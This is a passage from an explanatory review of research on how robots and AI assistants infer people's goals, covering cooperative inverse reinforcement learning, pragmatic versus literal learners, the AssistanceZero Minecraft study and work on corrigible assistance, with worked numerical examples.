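The researchers wrote the puzzles to contain this kind of ambiguity, and the simulated person who received the help planned the way CLIPS assumes people plan. The comparison with the human raters is better evidence that the model resembles ordinary judgment. Its estimates of the goal correlated at 0.93 with the raters' average, although the raters were watching someone else make a request. CLIPS also needs a complete list of possible goals, and it can't ask questions.

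According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), this whole line of work resolves ambiguity using only the instruction and earlier actions, which the system already has. One of the newer methods it describes gives a language model a vague command, a demonstration and a reference path, and has it infer the unstated goal.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) lets a robot infer goals without a fixed list and ask the person questions. For example, someone might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and put water on to boil. A language model suggests dishes that fit both the words and the actions, scores them, and revises the list after every step. In simulated cooking tasks and a small real-world trial, the robot made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions.

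The robot measures its uncertainty as a fraction of the maximum possible for the number of dishes on its list. It asks a question when that fraction exceeds a threshold representing the current burden of interrupting the cook. If red and white sauce are equally likely, the fraction is 1. If red is 90% likely, it is 0.47. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would ask in the first case and go ahead with red in the second. The threshold jumps after each question and then falls again, so that the robot doesn't pester the cook. The robot chooses a question by estimating how much the answers would reduce its uncertainty on average. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a fruit parfait.

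This rule doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. The robot is as uncertain when evenly split between two sauces as when evenly split between a dish with peanuts and one without, so it would be equally ready to ask about either choice, even if a guest is allergic to peanuts.

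## What changes when human and learner plan around each other?

Most of the models so far hold one side's behaviour fixed. Either a learner interprets a person who follows a known rule, or a teacher picks examples for a learner that updates by a known rule. But when two people cook together, each adjusts to the other. If your friend reaches for the wrong pan, you hold up the right one, and she understands that you did it to help her.

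*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this kind of teamwork as a game between a human and a robot. The game has the same name as the paper, shortened to CIRL, but later papers mostly call it an assistance game.

### One reward function, known to one player

A robot that watches its owner make coffee could use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to work out that she wants coffee. The robot shouldn't want coffee for itself, so designers must give it the fixed aim of getting her what she wants. An efficient demonstration also leaves out much of what the robot needs to know, such as where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

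An assistance game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another. It also has a set of possible reward functions, and both players know how likely each one is. At the start, chance picks the true reward function *r*, and only the human sees it. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They then both earn

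*r*(state, human's action, learner's action)

with later rewards discounted by γ as before. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total. The learner's policy can use only the states and actions it has seen, so it has to maximise a score that it can't look up.

The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning. The human teaches only if a better-informed learner will earn them both more reward, and the learner has the same reason to learn from her. Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it treated the human as part of the environment, so she had no incentive to teach.

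### When an expert demonstration is the wrong lesson

Suppose a woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more to her. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this kind of expert would infer that θ is below 0.5, guess the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each instead, the robot would conclude that she values the two equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own turn but gain 4.1 on the robot's.

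With this robot, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response to her new policy is to keep its own policy unchanged, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as an isolated expert isn't always the human's best policy, even when the robot expects her to act that way.

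The proof doesn't show that the difference is large. In this game, she should change her behaviour for only 11% of the possible values of θ, and the average total rises from 69 to 69.3.

The difference was clearer in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot from the middle of a map for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random place and had to collect reward by itself. The reward was a weighted sum of either three or ten features of each location. Because the human's exact best response would have taken too long to compute, the researchers used an approximation that picked the path with the highest score:

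reward along the path − η × (difference between the features on this path and those a robot that knew *r* would visit)²

Here η sets how much weight the human gives to teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where the peak was but little else. The instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot earned more reward and inferred the reward function more accurately after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. This held for both numbers of features tested.

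The robot in these tests was a literal learner, so the gain came entirely from better demonstrations. It learned best when it assumed the human was moderately rational. It learned nothing if it assumed the human acted randomly. If it assumed the human was perfectly rational, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human couldn't show which one was right.

The simulated teacher also knew exactly how the robot would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless predict that experienced users will give demonstrations designed for fast learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, cautions that people may find it easier to perform a task almost optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher has to think about the robot's learning as well as the task. Ho and colleagues' grid players often missed the more informative route even when trying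 to teach.

### One planner for two players

When two players have different information, their best pair of policies is generally very hard to compute. An assistance game is easier to solve because the human's only private information is the reward function, which she knows from the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single planner, a coordinator who doesn't know what the human wants. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a complete rule, such as "if you want soup, chop tomatoes, and if you want a sandwich, slice bread". The human follows the part of the rule that matches what she wants. The coordinator sees her action, uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about what she wants, and plans the next step.

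This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the sequential decision problem described earlier but with part of the state, here the reward function, hidden from the planner. The coordinator doesn't have to remember the whole history, because the current state and the robot's belief about the reward function are enough to plan optimally.

The robot can interpret the human's action because it knows which rule she received, but nobody hands out such rules in a real kitchen. The solution therefore gives the best result the two could achieve if they agreed on everything before the human knew what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players this way is unrealistic, though they think the solutions might help train people as teachers. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies.

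### Choices and beliefs that depend on each other

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac and colleagues replace this prior agreement with a model of how people choose. The human follows the Boltzmann choice model, but the value of her action now includes how it will affect the robot's later help. The robot knows this and interprets her action accordingly:

P(she picks *a* if *r* is right) ∝ exp(β × value of *a* by *r*, given the robot's new belief)

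robot's new belief in *r* ∝ P(she picks *a* if *r* is right) × old belief in *r*

Neither line can be solved alone. The value of the human's action depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on its new belief. That belief depends on how likely she was to pick the action. Solving the two together, starting from the last step of the task and working backwards, gives a solution called a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

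Suppose a cook wants soup, but the robot starts 70% sure that she wants salad. Tomatoes go into both dishes, while spinach goes only into the salad and would ruin the soup. She chops one ingredient, in this case tomatoes, and the robot then finishes whichever dish it thinks she is more likely to want. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 2.

A literal robot assumes the human acted as if the robot already knew what she wanted. If she wanted salad, either ingredient would do, so she would chop tomatoes half the time. If she wanted soup, she would chop them 88% of the time. After seeing her chop tomatoes, the robot raises its probability that she wants soup from 30% to 43%. Salad is still more likely, so it makes salad.

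In the equilibrium, the robot makes soup if she chops tomatoes and salad if she chops spinach. A cook who wants salad therefore has good reason to chop spinach, and would chop tomatoes only 12% of the time. After seeing tomatoes, the robot is 76% sure that she wants soup, so it makes soup. Its interpretation fits her choices, and her choices fit its interpretation. (As with the red and blue buttons, this isn't the only equilibrium. The robot could also make salad whatever she chopped.)

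The model assumes that the human can work out what the robot currently believes, and that she sees its action before choosing her own. It treats her errors about the robot's belief as random choices in the Boltzmann formula. The robot also has to know β.

Fisac and colleagues tested the equilibrium in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The human and the robot could both chop or slice, but only the robot could purée tomatoes or toast bread. They earned a reward only if they finished the recipe the human had chosen. The robot initially considered four recipes equally likely, and the table shows how often the pair made the right one.

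| How the simulated human chose | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When the human made many mistakes, her actions revealed so little that neither method worked well. At β = 5, the equilibrium more than doubled the success rate.

The humans were all simulated, and their behavior matched the robot's model of them. The human also differs between the two columns. In the first, she acts as an expert and ignores what the robot will infer, while in the second she teaches. The results therefore show the combined benefit of changing both the human and the robot, and don't isolate the benefit of changing only the robot.

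*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) paired different kinds of humans and robots in a similar simulation with four recipes. Most of the gain came from having a human who taught. A perfectly rational human who taught always got the right dish, even with a robot that expected a perfectly rational human who didn't teach. When a rational human didn't teach, the pair succeeded 67% to 74% of the time, whichever of four models of the human the robot used.

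### Planning for more recipes

The coordinator's rules quickly become too many as recipes are added. With three ingredients and the option to wait, the human has four possible actions. A rule assigns one of these actions to each recipe, so there are 4⁴ = 256 rules for four recipes and 4,096 for six. The planner has to consider each rule together with each robot action.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid this search. While planning, the algorithm already has the robot's intended reply to each action the human might take. The human knows her own wishes, so the algorithm can calculate what she would do for each recipe and ignore all the other rules. This changes the Bellman update, the step that calculates an action's value from the values of what can follow, but the algorithm still finds the best policy. With two ingredients and three recipes, the computing time fell from 395 seconds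 to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, and the new one took 0.16 seconds. For a more restricted class of assistance games, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that one round of best responses is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium.

The new update also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational. She can follow the Boltzmann model or any other rule that computes each action's probability from the actions' values. Those values still have to include the robot's future replies, so the model describes people who choose carelessly better than it describes people who misjudge what the robot will do.

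One of its solutions shows how much the players have to understand about each other. The human wants either a sandwich, which needs bread and meat, or a soup, which also needs tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. The human then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. If she does nothing, the robot makes a sandwich, because it expects her to start on the tomatoes if she wants soup. It would make the same inference about a real cook who wanted soup but had stopped to answer the door.

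Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained by each method. Each human-robot pair had only two turns to make a dish, from two to five possible recipes. With up to four recipes, both robots did about equally well. With five, the robot that expected teaching did significantly better. Ten of the 12 people preferred it.

The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't. This may have affected participants' behaviour and ratings, and it gave them some of the prior coordination that a real user would lack. But many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots. One said she always chose ingredients to "eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". Most participants had a technical background, and the researchers call the study very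 preliminary.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger game, in which a human and an AI assistant build a house together in Minecraft but only the human can see the plan. Both earn a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one when either makes a mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

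A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the human's plan gets most blocks wrong at first, so it first learns to stop building. The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The algorithm then searches possible moves using these predictions, much as the chess program AlphaZero does.

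In simulations, a model of a human builder completed 71% of the house alone, using 200 actions to place or remove blocks. With AssistanceZero as its assistant, the pair completed 80% and the human model used 158 actions. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

To keep the problem manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues define the human's policy as depending only on the plan and the current state of the building. The assistant then learns the best response to that fixed policy. This makes the human part of the environment again, as in the 2014 model, so the assistant adapts to the human, but the modeled human doesn't plan around the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as showing that an optimal human policy of this kind exists, but the result in that paper lets the best policies depend on the robot's belief as well. This dependence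 matters for teaching because a person has no reason to show the robot something it already knows.

In practice, the human models were less rigid than the definition. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of which had an experienced player as the assistant. Some models learned to imitate these recordings, and they predicted people's moves better when they could use earlier moves. These models could therefore learn some of the ways people adapt to a helper, without calculating what the helper believes.

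Models that simply maximised reward, including one that approximated the Boltzmann model, predicted people's moves badly and built far too fast. They finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Pure imitation was too slow, reaching only 17%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 44%, and assistants trained with this kind of model generally worked best. Assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst. This is a problem for algorithms that assume Boltzmann choice, which is mathematically convenient but can be a poor substitute for a person.

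Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each person practised building a house, then built it four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an AI trained to imitate a human assistant. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed other blocks with the same mistake.

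The study is good evidence that an assistant can help real people without knowing their goal. But it doesn't test Fisac and colleagues' equilibrium, because nobody solved for a human who plans around the assistant's beliefs. The participants also had a complete plan in front of them, which few people have when they start a project at home.

### Learning a code over many rounds

A human and an assistant who can't agree on a code beforehand might still develop one with practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a version of the game with many short rounds. In each round, the human has a wish, possibly a new one, and chooses an action. The assistant sees the action but not the wish, and responds. It then sees the reward for its response, but not the rewards that other responses would have brought.

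The benchmark for the pair's total reward is the best fixed code in hindsight. A code consists of one rule that links wishes to human actions and another that links those actions to responses. There are far too many codes to try them all. Ten wishes, five human actions and five responses already allow about 30 billion.

The new algorithms are efficient and guarantee that, over enough rounds, the pair's average reward will approach at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed code would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, though the pair may do better in a particular game. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds without prior coordination, but only about four times as many if the two start with a shared way to translate sequences of human actions into policies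 for the assistant.

This guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. In every round, she feeds all her past wishes into an optimiser and follows the policy it returns. The optimiser changes her policy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Real users are unlikely to choose their actions this way. The guarantee also requires the sequence of wishes to be fixed before the game begins, so it doesn't cover someone who asks for tea today because the assistant made bad coffee yesterday.

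## Is it safer to read people literally or as teachers?

Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot did well in a simulated kitchen where the human taught exactly as the robot expected. An assistant in a real kitchen usually doesn't know whether a person is teaching. It may take a lesson literally, or it may treat something she did for her own convenience as a lesson. Milli and Dragan compared these two mistakes and proved that, under fairly mild conditions, reading a teacher literally gives at least as good a result as reading a literal human as a teacher.

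### The ranking and its proof

Human and learner share one payoff, as in any assistance game. It can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the learner's guess about the reward function. If U(human, learner) is the average payoff for a pair, the ranking is

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof takes one line for each ≥ sign:

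1. The pragmatic learner is the best response to a pedagogic human, so no other learner does better with her.
2. The pedagogic human chooses her behaviour to suit a literal learner, so with that learner she does at least as well as a literal human.
3. The literal learner is the best response to a literal human, so no other learner does better with her.

The proof assumes much less about the human than about the learner. The learner must respond optimally to the kind of human it is designed for, but the human can make any mistakes as long as the pair does at least as well when she tries to teach a literal learner as when she doesn't. The same proof works at higher levels of mutual reasoning, where a learner that overestimates the human's reasoning by one step does no better than one that underestimates it by one step.

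### What each pair earns in the park

Suppose the learner in the park example, which starts out 50% sure that grass is fine, must cross the park itself after watching the person. It earns 3 for walking on grass that is allowed, loses 1 for walking on grass that is forbidden, and gets 0 for staying off. It should walk on the grass whenever it gives "grass is fine" a probability above 1/4, because the expected gain is then larger than the expected loss.

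Both learners therefore cross after seeing someone on the grass. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal learner (at 1/3) still crosses, while the pragmatic learner (at 0) stays off.

| Human | Learner | Payoff if grass is fine | Payoff if grass is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1.0 |
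| Literal | Pragmatic | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The pragmatic learner gets the least reward with a literal human, because half the time the human takes the pavement for no particular reason, and the learner then avoids grass it could have used.

Here "safer" means scoring better on average, which can involve doing more damage. In this example, the literal learner tramples the lawn every time it is forbidden, while the pragmatic learner never does. The literal learner still scores better because the damage is small compared with the benefit of a short cut. If the penalty for crossing forbidden grass were 2 instead of 1, the literal learner would also stay off after seeing someone on the pavement, and both learners would score the same.

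The ranking also compares pairs with different humans, but a designer can choose only the learner. With a teacher, the literal learner earns 0.5 less than the pragmatic one. With a literal human, the pragmatic learner earns 0.25 less than the literal one. In the park, wrongly assuming that people are literal therefore loses more than wrongly assuming that they teach. The literal learner's advantage is a better worst result, 1.0 compared with 0.75. A designer who cares about the average should choose the pragmatic learner if more than a third of people teach.

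That threshold depends on how well the teachers teach. The milder teacher described earlier walks on allowed grass only three times in four, so she and a pragmatic learner average 1.125, barely more than the 1.0 she would get with a literal one. If all the teachers are like her, the pragmatic learner is better only when teachers make up more than two-thirds of the population.

A learner might also work out from experience what kind of person it is dealing with, as people seem to do. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, participants followed building instructions from a reliable speaker, whose omissions they could safely fill in from context, and an unreliable one, whose omissions they couldn't. Participants who asked any questions did so on 37% of trials with the unreliable speaker and 28% with the reliable one.

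### A test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the coloured-tile walks that Ho and colleagues had recorded from people playing for points and people trying to teach. Each learner started by treating all eight reward functions as equally likely, updated their probabilities after every step, and guessed the most likely one at the end. Milli and Dragan measured how often each learner guessed correctly.

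The literal learner assumed that people follow the Boltzmann choice model. The pragmatic learner assumed that they do so while also earning a bonus for teaching:

reward for a step = points for the step + κ × rise in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function

Here κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. The researchers used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched people's demonstrations, so the pragmatic learner had about as good a model as was available in cognitive science.

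It didn't help. The pairs came out in this order, from most to least accurate:

1. people trying to teach, with the literal learner
2. people trying to teach, with the pragmatic learner
3. people playing for points, with the literal learner
4. people playing for points, with the pragmatic learner

As the theorem predicts, the literal learner did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic learner did with people who weren't. The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic learner will do better than the literal one when people teach, but here it did slightly worse. That difference wasn't significant, so the data don't establish that literal learners are better with teachers, but the pragmatic learner showed no advantage with them even though it was designed to learn from them.

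When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one, as expected. So the learner's algorithm wasn't at fault, and real teachers must differ from the model in some way.

### Teachers who don't always teach

Perhaps some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the people who played for points better, but the pedagogic model fitted only 70.0% of those told to teach better. Each group had only about 30 people, so the pedagogic model's share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from half to just over 80%.

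They then simulated a population in which people followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

They also tried a version in which each person, at each step, follows the pedagogic model with probability α and the literal model otherwise. The best single value for the teaching group was 0.5, and at that value the pragmatic learner still got 97% right. But individuals varied a lot, and many were close to one style or the other. When the simulation gave each person their own α, accuracy fell to 90% again. So a learner that does well with the average teacher can still do badly with quite a few actual teachers.

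This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the simulated pragmatic learner was more accurate than the literal one, but with real people it was no better. Real teachers must depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan prefer the literal learner mainly because it was more robust to departures they hadn't thought of. That is a reasonable inference from one experiment, but it used only one kind of task and one model of teaching, and another model might be more robust.

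### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan used the mixture to give the pragmatic learner a more realistic model of teachers, but the learner was no better at inferring the reward function. The mixture did predict people's steps far better than either pure model. Even a mixture with α at 0.01 or 0.99 did so, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the steps people took.

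They constructed an example with nine observations to show how this can happen. The observations could be nine mornings on which someone wants either tea or coffee and fetches a teapot, a mug or a coffee grinder. Two models make the same predictions about what she fetches when she wants tea, but different predictions when she wants coffee.

| | Teapot | Mug | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she fetched on three tea mornings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
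| What she fetched on six coffee mornings | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if she wants tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, if she wants coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, if she wants coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches her habits exactly. Its predictive likelihood, the probability it gives the nine observations, is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times model B's.

A learner has to reason the other way, from the object to the drink. Suppose it starts with equal belief in tea and coffee. With either model, a teapot can only mean tea and a grinder can only mean coffee, so the models differ only on the three mornings when she fetches a mug. Model A says that a mug is equally likely either way, so the learner stays at 1/2 each time. The probability it gives to the right answer on all three mornings is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. With model B, a mug means coffee with probability 2/3. She wanted tea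 on one of those mornings and coffee on the other two, so the result is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148. This is the inferential likelihood, and the model that predicts her worse has the higher one. (The published text has an exponent of 3 in place of the 2. That would give 8/81, or 0.099, and reverse the conclusion, so it appears to be a slip.)

The example works partly because the learner's prior belief is wrong. She wanted coffee on two-thirds of the mornings, but the learner expected half, and model B's error happens to offset this. If the learner had started with a 2/3 probability for coffee, model A would have scored 4/27 (about 0.148) and model B 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would also have been better for inference. On average, no other combination can outperform a model and a prior that are both exactly right.

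Wrong prior beliefs don't explain the pragmatic learner's trouble in the tile experiment. Everyone played under all eight reward functions, so equal prior beliefs were correct and the trouble must have come from the model of the person. No such model is exactly right, and a model can improve its predictions by capturing habits unrelated to the goal, such as which hand someone uses to pick up a mug. Milli and Dragan mention the alternative of fitting a model directly to recover people's goals. This is harder to compute, because every adjustment to the model changes the comparison between all the possible reward functions.

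### Learners outside the theorem

Some experiments seem to contradict the ranking. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in any of 35 ways. They paired two kinds of artificial teacher with two kinds of learner. If the goal is to put the blue block next to the green one, and the red block is already beside the green one, a naive teacher may push the blue block up to both. A pedagogical teacher instead moves the green block towards the blue one, which makes the goal clear. In 500 ambiguous cases, the naive teacher gave the same demonstration for two different goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher.

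The researchers scored each pair by multiplying how often the learner identified the goal by how often it could reach a goal.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Naive, literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 |

With 100 demonstrations, the naive teacher and pragmatic learner did far better than two of the pairs that the theorem ranks above them. But "pragmatic" means something different here. The learner earns an extra reward during training whenever it can tell from its own movements which goal it was pursuing. This makes its behaviour less ambiguous and its guesses about others more accurate, but it has no model of its teacher. The theorem doesn't apply because the literal learner, which interprets demonstrations using its own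 half-trained behaviour, isn't the best possible response to a naive teacher. The result supports training learners with this extra reward, but it isn't evidence for or against assuming that people are teaching.

The proof also assumes that the pedagogic human adapts to the literal learner, and this can fail too. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) simulated learners acquiring a language from a speaker. Those that ignored pragmatics struggled when the speaker communicated pragmatically, and those with a model of the speaker did significantly better. A speaker who leaves out whatever a competent listener can fill in isn't adapting to a beginner, so a literal learner may be better off with someone who spells everything out.

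### When one action suits two goals

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, July 2026) replies to Milli and Dragan. Fisac had also led the work on the pragmatic-pedagogic kitchen. The paper concerns a weakness that literal learners have even when they model the person correctly.

A person and a robot are building a shape, starting with one block on top of another. The person wants either an upside-down T, which needs a block on each side of the bottom one, or an L, which needs one block at the side and one on top. She places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns them a point and each wrong one loses them a point.

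If she wants the T, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the L, she can put it at the side or on top, and a literal human does each half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, a literal learner's belief in the T therefore goes from *b* to

*b* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*) × 1/2) = 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

Suppose she wants the T, but the robot initially believes there is a 20% chance that she does. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief in the T rises to 1/3. It still thinks the L is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes an L. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes sure she wants the L and puts the last block at the side, which also makes an L. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the T is below 1/3, neither move gets her the T.

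Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise it, because the formula already describes someone who never makes a mistake. In general, if an action is one of *k* best actions for the goal she has and one of *m* best actions for the other, the ceiling is

*m* × *b* ÷ (*m* × *b* + *k* × (1 − *b*))

If *k* and *m* are equal, the learner learns nothing from the action. The cook who wanted soup in the earlier example faced the same limit, since chopping tomatoes could not have raised the literal robot's belief in soup from 30% to more than 46%.

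The ceiling applies to a single action. If the robot waited for her to place another block, she could put it on the other side, which would complete the T and remove all doubt. Lazarski and Fisac therefore describe the literal robot as incorrigible only in the short term.

### How a pragmatic learner gets past the ceiling

A human who wants the L has a reason to prefer one position over the other only if she thinks about how the robot will respond. A literal human does not think about this, but the pragmatic learner assumes that the human does.

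Lazarski and Fisac begin with a literal robot that follows the Boltzmann model and so sometimes picks the worse action. At β = 1 and with the same 20% starting belief, this robot would follow a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time. It would follow a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. A person who anticipates this can work out her expected score:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
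|---|---|---|
| The T | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L should now put her block on top, because a block at the side makes the robot more likely to build a T by mistake. Only someone who wants the T should put her block at the side. A pragmatic robot that expects people to choose this way will be certain that the person wants the T when it sees a block at the side, whatever it believed beforehand. It then adds the other side block.

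That certainty requires a person who reliably picks the better option. If the robot assumes her β is 2, its belief in the T rises only to 42%, and it still builds an L. That belief crosses 50% when β is just under 3 and reaches 95% when β is 10.

The result also depends on the imagined literal robot making mistakes. If it never made any, it would build an L whatever she did, and she would again have no reason to prefer one position. The more reliable the imagined robot is, the smaller the difference between her options, and the more careful she has to be to act on it. If the imagined robot's β is 5 instead of 1, hers has to be about 20 for the pragmatic robot's belief in the T to pass 50%. If the imagined robot's β is 10, hers has to be over 500. Few people would notice such a small difference, but they wouldn't need to if they already knew the code, which Lazarski and Fisac compare to one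 of Schelling's focal points.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

The steps just described (a literal human, a literal robot, a person who teaches that robot, and a robot that interprets that person) make up one round of best responses. In many assistance games further rounds would change the answer. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round gives an optimal equilibrium if the game meets two conditions at the current state and belief:

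- Each goal has its own best teaching actions, and no action is best for two goals.
- Teaching costs nothing, so after any of these actions the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The proof also takes both players' β to infinity. The person's action then reveals her goal, the robot plans from there knowing that goal, and no pair of policies could do better. Checking the conditions and finding the code takes computation proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, which is far less than solving a general assistance game takes.

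These conditions are hard to meet. There must be at least as many actions as goals, so two positions for a block can't distinguish three shapes. The example of the woman who needed paperclips and staples fails the cost condition, because she had to give up 0.02 on her own turn to show the robot what she wanted. Lazarski and Fisac leave to later work the games in which an action rules out some goals but doesn't identify a single one.

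The theorem is the basis for calling the robot corrigible. In AI safety, "corrigible" usually describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Here it means that the person always has an action that will lead the robot to the goal she wants, however strongly it believed she wanted another. A robot could have this property and still resist being switched off.

For their block-building results, Lazarski and Fisac calculated what the two robots would believe given different starting beliefs and values of β. They tested none of this on people.

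### Where the two papers conflict

They don't conflict about the ranking, which holds in Lazarski and Fisac's own example. If the robot starts with a 20% belief in the T and people do want it 20% of the time, the four pairs earn the following on average:

| | Pragmatic learner | Literal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Literal human | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot loses points with a literal human because she may put her block at the side when she wants the L, and the robot then builds a T. Both papers also agree that a pragmatic learner is the better partner for someone who teaches as the model expects. Lazarski and Fisac don't dispute the results from the coloured tiles and offer no competing data.

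Milli and Dragan conclude that a designer should prefer the literal learner when the model of the person is wrong. They also suggest that simpler robots might be better overall if people find them easier to teach. Lazarski and Fisac, by contrast, write that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives people more control over the outcome.

Each conclusion depends on how success is measured. Milli and Dragan measure what happens given how people actually behave, while Lazarski and Fisac measure what a person could bring about if she chose the right action. With the pragmatic robot, someone who wants an L can always get one by putting her block on top. A literal human still puts it at the side half the time, and the robot's responsiveness then gives her the wrong shape. The extra control is useful only to people who know or can guess how the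 robot interprets each placement.

So "regardless of modeling accuracy" applies to the person's options but not to her results. In the block example, the pragmatic robot earns more on average only if more than half of its users choose their blocks with the robot's inference in mind. Neither paper measures how many people would do this.

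## How wrong can the model of the person be before inference fails?

Milli and Dragan's pragmatic learner lost its advantage because real teachers differed from its model of them in ways nobody has identified. Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so a designer needs to know which errors matter and how much. Watching people more closely isn't enough to correct the model, because behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of it come from a person's goals and which from their mistakes.

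### One call at poker, two opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

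If Alice wants money, her call makes sense because Bob probably has the weaker hand. But she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot. Then her call makes sense if she infers from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice acts sensibly under both.

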